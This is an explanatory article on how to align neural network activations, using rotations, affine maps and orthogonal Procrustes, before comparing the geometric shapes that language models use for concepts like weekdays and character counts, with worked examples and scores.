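# Aligning representations across neural networks before comparing their geometry

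## Why shapes found in two models cannot be compared directly

Representational alignment is a family of methods for bringing the internal activity of two neural networks into a common frame, so that researchers can compare what the networks have learned. Psychologists, statisticians and neuroscientists developed most of these methods for other purposes. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have found that some concepts form simple geometric shapes inside language models. For example, the seven days of the week lie on a circle, and the number of characters so far on a line of text lies on a twisting curve. A shape found in only one model may be an accident of that model, so it is natural to ask whether a second model contains the same shape. Laying a picture of one over a picture of the other does not answer this question because of how networks store numbers.

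A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that a layer produces for a given input, and the layer's width is the length of that list. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a set of inputs gives a cloud of points there.

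GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and keeps a vector for each token. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this way of viewing it. Both the circle and the curve lie in the residual stream.

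### How researchers find a shape

A researcher first chooses inputs that differ mainly in the concept of interest. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each day of the week into sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and averaged each day's activations over the templates. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each sentence and leaves seven points, one per day. The researcher then centres the points by subtracting their mean from each, which moves the mean to the origin and removes whatever all seven have in common.

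The points are then plotted along their principal components. The first component is the direction along which the centred points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A point's coordinate on each axis is its inner product with that direction, and two or three coordinates are often enough to show the shape. The useful axes are not always the first ones. When Gupta and colleagues added clock times to their prompts, the first component mostly followed the hour, and the ring of weekdays lay in the second and third.

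In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using a search that did not specify weekdays in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then grouped similar directions. In one group, the second and third principal components showed the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Another group gave a circle of months.

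Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found the curve of character counts while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). They averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last newline. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Plotted on the first three components, the averages trace something like a helix. Later papers report both shapes in other models.

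Researchers add the line that joins the weekday points. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward Tuesday, which suggested that the arcs between days represent the times in between. Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and found that explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the arcs either. Comparing weekdays between models therefore means comparing seven positions, and the smooth ring drawn through them adds no information.

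### Why coordinate 17 has no counterpart

Even when two models have the same architecture and training text, coordinate 17 of the first need not have the same role as coordinate 17 of the second, as a short piece of algebra shows. Subtracting one model's seven weekday averages from the other's, coordinate by coordinate, therefore may not give a meaningful comparison.

Let h be the residual stream at some token, written as a row of numbers, and let W be the next layer's input matrix, so that the layer receives hW. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so that QQᵀ = I. If we rotate the stream to hQ and replace W with QᵀW, the layer still receives (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. If we also rotate the matrices that write into the stream to match, the whole network gives the same outputs even though nearly every number in its residual stream has changed. *Teacher Supervision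 over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically to about fourteen decimal places. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves it for a complete transformer and, as a corollary, shows that outputs alone will not reveal a rotated copy.

The normalisation that transformers apply between h and W could invalidate this argument. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, and a rotation does not change length (*QuaRot*, 2024). The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026), so the argument covers only rotations that keep this direction in place. That is a small restriction in a space of 768 dimensions.

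Nothing in the architecture favours one Q over another, so chance at the start of training must determine it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small research model of width 512. The versions differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. For pairs of versions, McCann fitted the orthogonal map R that best carries one model's activations onto the other's. If the coordinates corresponded, R would be close to the identity matrix I. For a random rotation, the distance ‖R − I‖ is about √(2 × 512) = 32, and the distances for the fitted maps were within 0.1% of that figure.

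The distance from the identity proves little by itself, because a map fitted to two unrelated point clouds would be about as far from it. McCann's other test gives stronger evidence. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after the rotation its explained variance was within 0.025 of its value on the seed it was trained on. The paper is a single-author preprint on small models, and it is not yet known whether the rotation is as close to uniformly random in large ones.

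Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained models, although the algebra gives no reason to expect this. They tentatively attribute it to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each coordinate separately. In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the effect disappeared when a small model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead. But even a coordinate that stands out may have a different number in each model, because swapping coordinates 17 and 403 throughout an untrained network gives an equally probable starting point, and Adam applies the same rule to both.

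Matching coordinates one by one also works poorly, even if they can be reordered. Neurons inside a layer are the best candidates for such matching because each passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives it an identity that a rotation would destroy. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to compare neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, looking for each neuron's best match anywhere in the other models. Only 1–5% of neurons had matches that consistently responded to the same inputs.

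Principal components do not reliably give two models matching axes, because the sign of a component is arbitrary and its rank depends on what else varies among the chosen inputs. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in components 2 and 3 of their GPT-2 group, but in the top two components of Mistral 7B when they used arithmetic prompts. When points are evenly spaced around a circle, the variance is also the same in every direction of the plane, so noise determines where the two axes fall. When Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B toward ideal circles in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, they had to account for this arbitrary orientation by first rotating each ideal pattern, and reflecting it if necessary, to match the model's own points.

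Activations from models of different widths cannot be subtracted from each other because the vectors have different lengths. An activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Padding the shorter vector with zeros makes subtraction possible, but it pairs coordinates by index, and there is no reason for coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in another, even when the models have the same width.

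### Pairing the rows

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) bases the comparison on inputs that both models share. Both models receive the same N inputs. Model A's activations form a data matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and model B's form a data matrix Y. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y come from the same input, but the columns of the two matrices have no known relation to each other and may differ in number. This pairing of rows is the correspondence that rotations, affine maps, canonical correlations and comparisons of kernels or distances all depend on.

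A row of X may also be an average activation. X has seven rows for the weekdays, one per day, and 150 for the counting curve. Averages help when two models split text into different tokens. A token in one model may have no counterpart in the other, but both models have activations for "42 characters since the last newline".

The methods assume that the pairing is correct. Suppose both models represent the weekdays as the corners of a regular heptagon, and a coding error pairs Monday in X with Tuesday in Y, Tuesday with Wednesday, and so on through the week. Some rotation will still fit the two tables perfectly, as it would with the correct pairing. Only uneven spacing shared by both models could reveal the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps between adjacent days range from 44° to 60°, compared with 51.4° in a regular heptagon, so there is some unevenness to use, but not much.

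### Three claims behind "the shape replicates"

A researcher who reports that a shape replicates in a second model may mean that both models contain the same kind of shape, that the same inputs lie at the same positions on it, or that the shape has the same function in both.

The weakest of these claims is that both models contain the same shape, such as a circle, and testing it doesn't require aligning one model to the other. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families separately. For each model, they looked for a linear projection in which the distances between, for instance, calendar dates match distances on an ideal circle, then measured the mismatch on held-out inputs. They did the same for lines, semicircles and clusters, and preferred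 the shape with the lowest mismatch. By this test, expressions of time had the same kinds of shape in all three families. Because each model was compared only with ideal shapes, the result doesn't show how any two of the models compare point by point.

Two models can both arrange the weekdays in a circle but put them in different orders. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, placing day k at k/7 of a turn puts them in calendar order. Placing day k at 2k/7 of a turn also spaces them evenly around the circle, but Monday is now between Thursday and Friday. No rotation or reflection moves every day from its position in the first arrangement to its position in the second.

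An alignment can test whether the same inputs occupy the same places in both models. It uses the correspondence to look for a map that brings each row of X close to its partner in Y, and the remaining misfit measures how far the places differ. How strict the test is depends on which maps the researcher allows. A rotation cannot repair the scrambled week, but an unrestricted linear map out of a wide layer can send seven points in general position to any seven locations. If a rotation fits well and the shape in one model is a circle, the other model has a circle too. A poor fit does not show that the circle is missing, since the scrambled week fits poorly even though both models have a circle.

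Models that contain the same shape may use it differently. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. In the two larger models, the researchers also moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's. In the early layers, this shifted the prediction almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so later layers in those models evidently use the circle.

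It is less clear how models use the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the question "what is six months after August?" through Llama-3.1-8B. They found that at layer 18 the model adds 6 and 8 in a base-10 code that it also uses for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 into February, so the model does not reach the answer by rotating the circle. A circle of answer months becomes reliably detectable at the final token only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues saw, because moving the month on the circle changes the number being added, whatever the method of addition. A second model might have an identical circle of months but add by rotation, as small networks trained only on modular addition do. Aligning the two circles would then give a perfect score to two models that work differently, because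 X and Y contain activations but not the weights that act on them.

Researchers can test what a shape does by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output, but the results need careful interpretation. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to sharpen its number circles, and its accuracy on month problems rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Because the trained model started from the original and still shared its coordinates, they could copy the sharpened positions into the original without alignment. This raised the original's accuracy only to 37.3%, so most of the improvement came from changes outside the circles. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace that holds the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. Even if a counting curve in another model aligns closely with this one, a researcher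 would have to run such an experiment there too before claiming that it has the same function.

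## Which differences between models an alignment should ignore

Rotating a model's residual stream, and its weights to match, changes nearly every number in the activations but leaves the output the same, so a comparison of two models should ignore rotations. It is less obvious whether it should also ignore a change of size, or a stretch that turns a circle into an ellipse. Choosing an alignment method decides this, because each method allows one class of transformations and counts only the differences that those transformations cannot remove. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the debate over similarity measures as a debate about this choice. Researchers cannot check which method gives the right answers, because they have no outside standard for a good similarity score.

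### From permutations to affine maps

Since X has one row per input, a linear transformation of model A's activation space multiplies X on the right. A permutation gives XP, where P reorders the columns. An orthogonal map gives XQ. A similarity transformation also allows uniform scaling and gives sXQ, with s > 0. An invertible affine map gives XA + 1bᵀ, where A is any invertible matrix, 1 is a column of ones and b is a shift applied to every row. Each class contains the ones before it. Centring both data matrices removes the shift, so the disagreement about which transformations to ignore is mostly about the matrix A.

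Klabunde and colleagues call a measure invariant to a class of transformations if applying any member of the class to the activations leaves the score unchanged. Such a measure cannot distinguish two models whose activations are related by a transformation in the class, even if the models differ in other ways. A match under a wide class is therefore weak evidence that the models are similar, while a mismatch is strong evidence that they differ. A measure invariant only to a narrow class may report a difference that comes only from the choice of coordinates.

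### A four-point example

Suppose that four inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in model A, which has width 2. They lie on a unit circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Model B receives the same inputs in the same order, and its activations are one of the following:

- (a) A rotated copy inside a wider space. With width 3, for instance, the points (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0), (−0.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, −1, 0) form the same circle in a tilted plane.
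- (b) A stretched copy: (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.
- (c) The original circle with the second and third points swapped: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The rotated copy keeps every distance in model A, with neighbours √2 apart and opposite points 2 apart. The extra width does not change these distances, and the same construction works for a whole network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns to turn a transformer into a wider one that computes the same function.

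In the stretched copy, the four sides are still equal, each √5 long, but one diagonal is now 4 and the other 2. The square's corner angles are now 53° and 127°. Measuring angles from the centre would miss the change, because the points happen to lie on the axes of the stretch, so neighbouring points are still 90° apart.

Without labels, a plot of the swapped circle would look the same as model A. With labels, we can see that the inputs now run 1, 3, 2, 4 around the circle, and no affine map can turn model A's arrangement into this one. In model A, the midpoint between inputs 1 and 3 coincides with the midpoint between inputs 2 and 4. Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, so these two would still coincide after any affine map, but in the swapped circle they are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

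### What each class preserves

| Property of the shape | Permutation | Rotation or reflection | Rotation with uniform scaling | Invertible affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates in which the points vary | preserved | can change | can change | can change |
| Distances | preserved | preserved | can change | can change |
| Distance ratios | preserved | preserved | preserved | can change |
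| Angles | preserved | preserved | preserved | can change |
| Roundness | preserved | preserved | preserved | can change |
| Planarity | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Dimension of the flat space that holds the points | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Cyclic order, up to direction | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Closedness (a loop stays a loop) | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |

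An affine map can turn any ellipse into a circle, so a comparison that allows affine maps cannot show that a model's points lie on a circle. For example, halving the first coordinate of the stretched copy (b) gives model A's points exactly. A researcher who aligned the two models this way would see a circle, but the fitted map would have produced it. The comparison would support only the weaker claim that the four points lie in a plane in the same cyclic order.

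Whether a transformation preserves a representation's dimension depends on how researchers measure it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the widest class of transformations that preserves them. Every invertible affine map preserves the exact rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the centred points vary. The participation ratio, defined as (Σλ)²/Σλ² for variances λ along the principal components, is preserved only by rotation and uniform scaling. Stretching model A leaves its rank at 2 but lowers its participation ratio from 2 to about 1.5.

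The last column of the table also assumes that the map has an inverse, and a map fitted by least squares may not have one. For example, a map that drops the second coordinate has no inverse. It sends model A's points to 1, 0, −1 and 0 on a line, so the second and fourth inputs coincide, and both the plane and the cyclic order are lost.

### The case for ignoring every invertible map

A network can absorb a rotation of its activations, and it can equally absorb any invertible matrix D, which may also stretch and shear them. If hD replaces the activations h and D⁻¹W replaces the next weight matrix W, the next layer still receives hW. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a change of description that alters nothing observable. On this view, the angle between two activations depends on the chosen coordinates,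 because a different D can change the angle without changing the network's function.

Cain tried this on a two-layer network trained to classify small images of handwritten digits. Inserting D after the hidden layer and compensating in the final classifier changed the logits (the raw output scores) by at most about 0.000015 and left every prediction the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change using Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct images across both lists. The mean overlap was 0.72. This corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so about 16% of neighbours changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers.

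Cain varied the strength of the stretch in a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. An orthogonal D did not change the cosine similarities. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour, although the network's predictions were again identical. These results confirm the algebra in small networks that are not transformers. They do not show that training ever produces two models that differ by such a stretch, because Cain inserted D by hand.

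Identifiability theory starts from the outputs and works out how far they determine the activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the main theorem for a family of models that includes language models. Such a model gives token y after text x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation, of width M, and g(y) is a vector of the same length belonging to the token. Comparing each token with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

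log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, assigns exactly the same probabilities. For a choice of M tokens y, let L be the matrix whose columns are the first model's differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Because the probabilities are equal, f(x)L = f′(x)L′ for every text x. If L is invertible, f(x) = f′(x)L′L⁻¹, so one fixed linear map converts the second model's final activations into the first's.

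The theorem requires equal widths and a condition called diversity, under which the final activations and the token vectors each span all M dimensions. GPT-2 should meet the diversity condition easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and a much smaller width. The theorem also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, which separately trained models almost never achieve. It covers only the final activations, and Nielsen and colleagues describe earlier layers as an open problem. It therefore doesn't cover the weekday circle or the counting curve, which both lie in earlier layers.

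When two models' output probabilities are only nearly equal, their activations can be almost linearly unrelated. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that use the same token vectors but assign them to tokens in a different order, with the activations rearranged to match. As they lengthened the token vectors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' outputs, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when an invertible linear map connects the activations, never rose above 0.001. A confident model gives almost all its probability to one token, so the arrangement of the others barely affects the divergence.

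The same paper reports a rearrangement much like the swapped points in (c) in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with final activations of width 2. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the networks was 0.55, although their test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. Their outputs were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this pair shows only that equally good models can have different geometry.

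Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that when two models' logits are close in mean squared distance, their final activations are close to linearly related. Having close logits is a stricter condition than having a small divergence. A small divergence implies close logits only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

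### The case for preserving relative scale

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that a change that doesn't affect a trained network's output may still affect its training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. For example, when a linear readout learns from the four points by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a step size of 0.25, each step multiplies the error in its weights along a direction of variance λ by 1 − 0.25λ. Model A's points have variance 0.5 in both directions, so after ten steps 26% of the error remains in each. In the stretched copy (b), the long axis has variance 2, so only 0.1% of the error remains along it, while 26% remains along the short axis. The two readouts could eventually compute the same function, but they differ after any finite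 number of steps.

Rotations have no such effect if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not a stretch. Their argument assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam, which updates each coordinate separately and so breaks the rotational symmetry. Fewer changes leave training with Adam unaffected, so its use gives no reason to ignore affine maps in general. A comparison must still allow rotations, because the models McCann compared, which were trained from different seeds, matched only after a rotation.

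Kornblith and colleagues also plotted the CIFAR-10 test images on the first two principal components of one layer in two trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The plots looked alike, so the directions of greatest variance were evidently similar in both networks. An affine-invariant measure discards how much variance each direction carries, so it gives the same score to networks that match only in their largest components as to networks that match only in their smallest. The same paper proves that such measures fail outright in layers at least as wide as the number of inputs, a particular problem for canonical correlation analysis.

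The dispute is partly about what a claim about shape describes. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But if a change that preserves the function could alter the geometry, the claim is about those weights and the procedure that produced them, and researchers must show that it holds across seeds and training runs before they generalise. Roundness is therefore worth trying to replicate. If two models could each have computed the same function with an ellipse, finding a circle in both is evidence that training tends to produce circles.

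### How much freedom a transformer leaves

Cain's argument does not carry over directly to the residual stream, because RMSNorm rescales each activation by its length before the next layer uses it. Doubling the first coordinate makes the activation (1, 0) twice as long but (1, 1) only 1.58 times as long, and no fixed matrix can undo a factor that varies from input to input. Uniform scaling avoids this problem because it multiplies all lengths equally, and rotations avoid it because they leave lengths unchanged. *SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, relies on this freedom to rotate activations.

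After normalising, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The argument for rotations requires absorbing these gains into the next weight matrix. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains are not absorbed and differ between coordinates, the only orthogonal maps that preserve the network are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. That class is too narrow for comparing shapes, since it would count a rotated copy of a circle as a different shape.

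Even a measurement within a single model can go wrong if it depends on coordinates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a common procedure for deciding how many principal components to keep, which shuffles each coordinate separately to create a baseline and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds it. Rotating the activations changed neither the model's function nor the components' variances, but it changed the number of components kept in 1,141 of 1,200 cases because the baseline depended on the orientation of the axes.

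Attention heads allow a wider range of transformations than the residual stream does. A head computes the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Yao and colleagues point out that this product stays the same if queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix and keys by its inverse transpose. The rotary position codes in many recent models restrict the choice of matrix but still permit some stretching, so keys that lie on a circle could be moved onto an ellipse without changing the output.

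For shapes in the residual stream, the architecture therefore supports a comparison up to rotation and uniform scaling. But the normalisation does little to rule out a stretch confined to one plane. If the plane accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length, doubling one axis makes the activation at most 1.5% longer, and the next weights could compensate for nearly all of the change. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a toy model with inputs on a circle, where two representations can be equivalent for every later computation that respects the circle's symmetry, even though no rotation maps one to the other. They would still differ under a comparison that allows only rotations.

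### Similar geometry in different coordinates

Two sets of activations can have the same geometry while storing the information along different directions. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish geometric similarity from coordinate alignment. Two sets are geometrically similar when the same inputs are near neighbours in both. They have coordinate alignment when a linear readout fitted to one set also works on the other without refitting. The paper calls coordinate alignment simply "alignment", though it involves no fitted map.

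The researchers generated pairs of artificial languages whose grammars shared their upper levels, which stand for meaning, and differed in their lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and local word order. They trained small transformers to predict the next token and compared each sentence's activations with those of its translation. In the middle layers, sentences with similar activations in one language tended to have translations with similar activations in the other. This also happened when they trained a separate transformer on each language, so neither had seen the other's data.

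Coordinate alignment required mixed-language sentences. Without them, a readout trained to recover a shared grammatical symbol from one language's activations transferred poorly to the other language in the same network, however much training data the network received. When a fraction ε of phrases appeared in the other language, the readout began to transfer once the training set reached a size proportional to 1/ε.

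Two languages can have the same geometry in a network even when a readout that works for one fails for the other. Suppose the network stores a meaning u as (u, 0) in one language and as (0, u) in the other. The distances among sentences are the same in both, but a readout of the first block receives only zeros in the second language. Doshi and colleagues used separate blocks of this kind in their theoretical network, and it still reproduced the similarity they had measured in trained networks. Swapping the blocks in one language, which is a permutation, would align it with the other. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates, so a readout's failure to transfer between them is not evidence against a shared geometry.

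The experiments are only suggestive about whether to align with rotations or affine maps. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve neighbour rankings, but stretching generally does not, so the agreement between separately trained networks is some evidence of more shared structure than an affine comparison could detect. But neighbourhoods can also stay similar under considerable distortion. In Cain's CIFAR-10 network, the lists of ten neighbours kept a Jaccard overlap of about 0.63 under the 20-fold stretch, so two models could have fairly similar neighbourhoods even if one had a circle and the other a long ellipse.

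## Matching by rotation with orthogonal Procrustes

To compare two models while ignoring only rotation, reflection and overall size, a researcher can find the rotation (with reflection allowed) that brings model B's points as close as possible to model A's, then measure the remaining misfit. Statisticians call the first step the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966 that needs only one matrix decomposition.

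### The algorithm

Let X and Y be the data matrices of two models with the same width, with matching rows.

1. Centre both matrices.
2. Divide each matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that both point clouds have norm 1.
3. Form the matrix XᵀY. Its entry in row i and column j measures how strongly coordinate i of model A varies together with coordinate j of model B across the inputs.
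4. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values.
5. Set Q = VUᵀ. The rows of YQ are model B's points after the best rotation.
6. Add up the singular values. The sum is the Procrustes similarity, which lies between 0 and 1.

The decomposition finds one direction in each model so that the inputs' positions along the two directions have the largest covariance. It then finds the next best pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Each singular value is the covariance of one pair, up to a constant, so directions in which the points vary widely count for more.

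### Why this rotation is the best one

An orthogonal matrix does not change lengths, so YQ has norm 1 like Y. Expanding the squared distance between the two clouds gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ) = 2 − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The closest fit is therefore the one with the largest trace. Substituting the decomposition, and using the fact that tr(AB) = tr(BA), gives

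tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SZ) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore at most s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches this value when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = VUᵀ. The smallest squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity.

If some singular values are zero, other choices of Q fit equally well. Seven centred weekday averages span at most six dimensions, so in GPT-2 small at least 762 of the 768 singular values are zero. The weekdays determine what Q does to at most six dimensions, and its effect on the rest is arbitrary. Fitting Q to the weekdays therefore aligns the two sets of weekday averages but reveals very little about how the two models' activation spaces correspond elsewhere.

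### Scaling, reflections and unequal widths

Without step 2, the distance also counts differences in size. If model A's four points lie on a circle of radius 1 and model B's lie in the same order on a circle of radius 2, this distance is 2, although the Procrustes similarity is 1. Keeping step 2 usually makes sense for shapes in the residual stream, because RMSNorm removes overall size anyway.

Some researchers fit a scale factor c along with the rotation and minimise ‖X − cYQ‖². When both clouds have norm 1, the best Q is the same as before, the best c equals the similarity s, and the remaining error is 1 − s². Papers may therefore report the same fit as either a similarity of 0.95 or 90% of the variance explained.

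Classical shape theory does not allow reflections because it treats left and right hands as different shapes. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) allows them because renumbering a network's coordinates can amount to a reflection. To exclude reflections, a researcher checks the determinant of VUᵀ. If it is −1, the researcher reverses the sign of the last column of V to get the best pure rotation, and subtracts the smallest singular value from the score instead of adding it.

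Allowing reflections can have a large effect on the score in two dimensions. If model B's four points run clockwise and model A's run anticlockwise, the score is 1 with reflections and 0 without them. In three or more dimensions, a rotation can turn the plane over, so the score is 1 either way. Excluding reflections therefore affects the comparison of two circles only if the researcher has first projected each model onto the plane of its circle.

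For models of different widths, XᵀY is rectangular (768 by 4,096 for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B), but the score is still the sum of its singular values. Harvey and colleagues show that this is the same as padding the narrower model's activations with zeros and finding the best rotation in the larger space. Padding only adds rows of zeros to XᵀY, which doesn't change the nonzero singular values. Unlike in direct subtraction, padding does no harm here because the rotation that follows can pair any direction with any other. Reducing the wider model to 768 principal components would also make the widths equal, but it changes the score if the discarded components contain any variance.

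The same paper proves that the Procrustes similarity equals the normalised Bures similarity from quantum information theory. This similarity can be computed from each model's table of inner products among the inputs, without fitting a rotation.

### Scores on the four-point example

Model A's four points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), already have mean zero, and their norm is √4 = 2. Leaving the matrices unscaled and dividing the sum of singular values by the product of the two norms at the end makes the calculation easier by hand.

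The rotated copy in three dimensions also has norm 2. The rows of XᵀY are (1.2, 0, 1.6) and (0, 2, 0). They are orthogonal and each has length 2, so both singular values are 2 and the score is (2 + 2)/(2 × 2) = 1.

The stretched copy has norm √10. XᵀY is diagonal with entries 4 and 2, so the score is 6/(2 × √10) = 0.949.

The swapped circle has norm 2, and XᵀY has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 0, so the score is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5. Every input has the same position in both models along the diagonal direction (1, −1), but the two sets of positions are uncorrelated along the other diagonal.

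The table adds two more extreme distortions, an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide and a circle flattened onto a line. The angle is the arccosine of the score.

| Model B's points | Score | Angle | Variance explained after rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy | 1 | 0° | 100% |
| Ellipse, 2:1 | 0.949 | 18° | 90% |
| Ellipse, 10:1 | 0.774 | 39° | 60% |
| Flattened onto a line | 0.707 | 45° | 50% |
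| Perfect circle, two points swapped | 0.5 | 60° | 25% |

A 2:1 distortion lowers the score by only 0.05, so a score of 0.95 is weak evidence that the second model's shape is round. Even the flattened copy, which is no longer a loop, scores higher than a perfect circle with two points swapped. A researcher who wants to claim roundness should also report the variances along the two axes, which differ by a factor of four in the 2:1 ellipse.

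The scrambled week, whose days go twice around the circle in calendar order, is a more extreme case. Every entry of XᵀY is zero because waves that complete one and two cycles over seven evenly spaced points are uncorrelated. The Procrustes similarity is therefore 0, even though both models place the days on a perfect circle.

Swapping two neighbouring points lowers the score much less when there are more points. The drop is 0.5 in the four-point circle, 0.11 in a regular heptagon of weekdays and 0.02 in a regular circle of twelve months. A score of 0.98 for months could mean that all twelve are slightly out of place or that two neighbours are swapped. Plotting the distance between each point and its partner after the rotation would distinguish the two cases.

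An inequality due to John von Neumann helps separate a difference in proportions from a difference in order. It uses the singular values of X and of Y, each sorted from largest to smallest, after both matrices are scaled to norm 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives an upper bound on the score, whatever the order of the inputs. For the 2:1 ellipse, the bound is 0.949, equal to the score, so the whole loss comes from unequal variances. The bound for the swapped circle is 1, so the whole loss there comes from where the inputs lie.

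### Comparing many models

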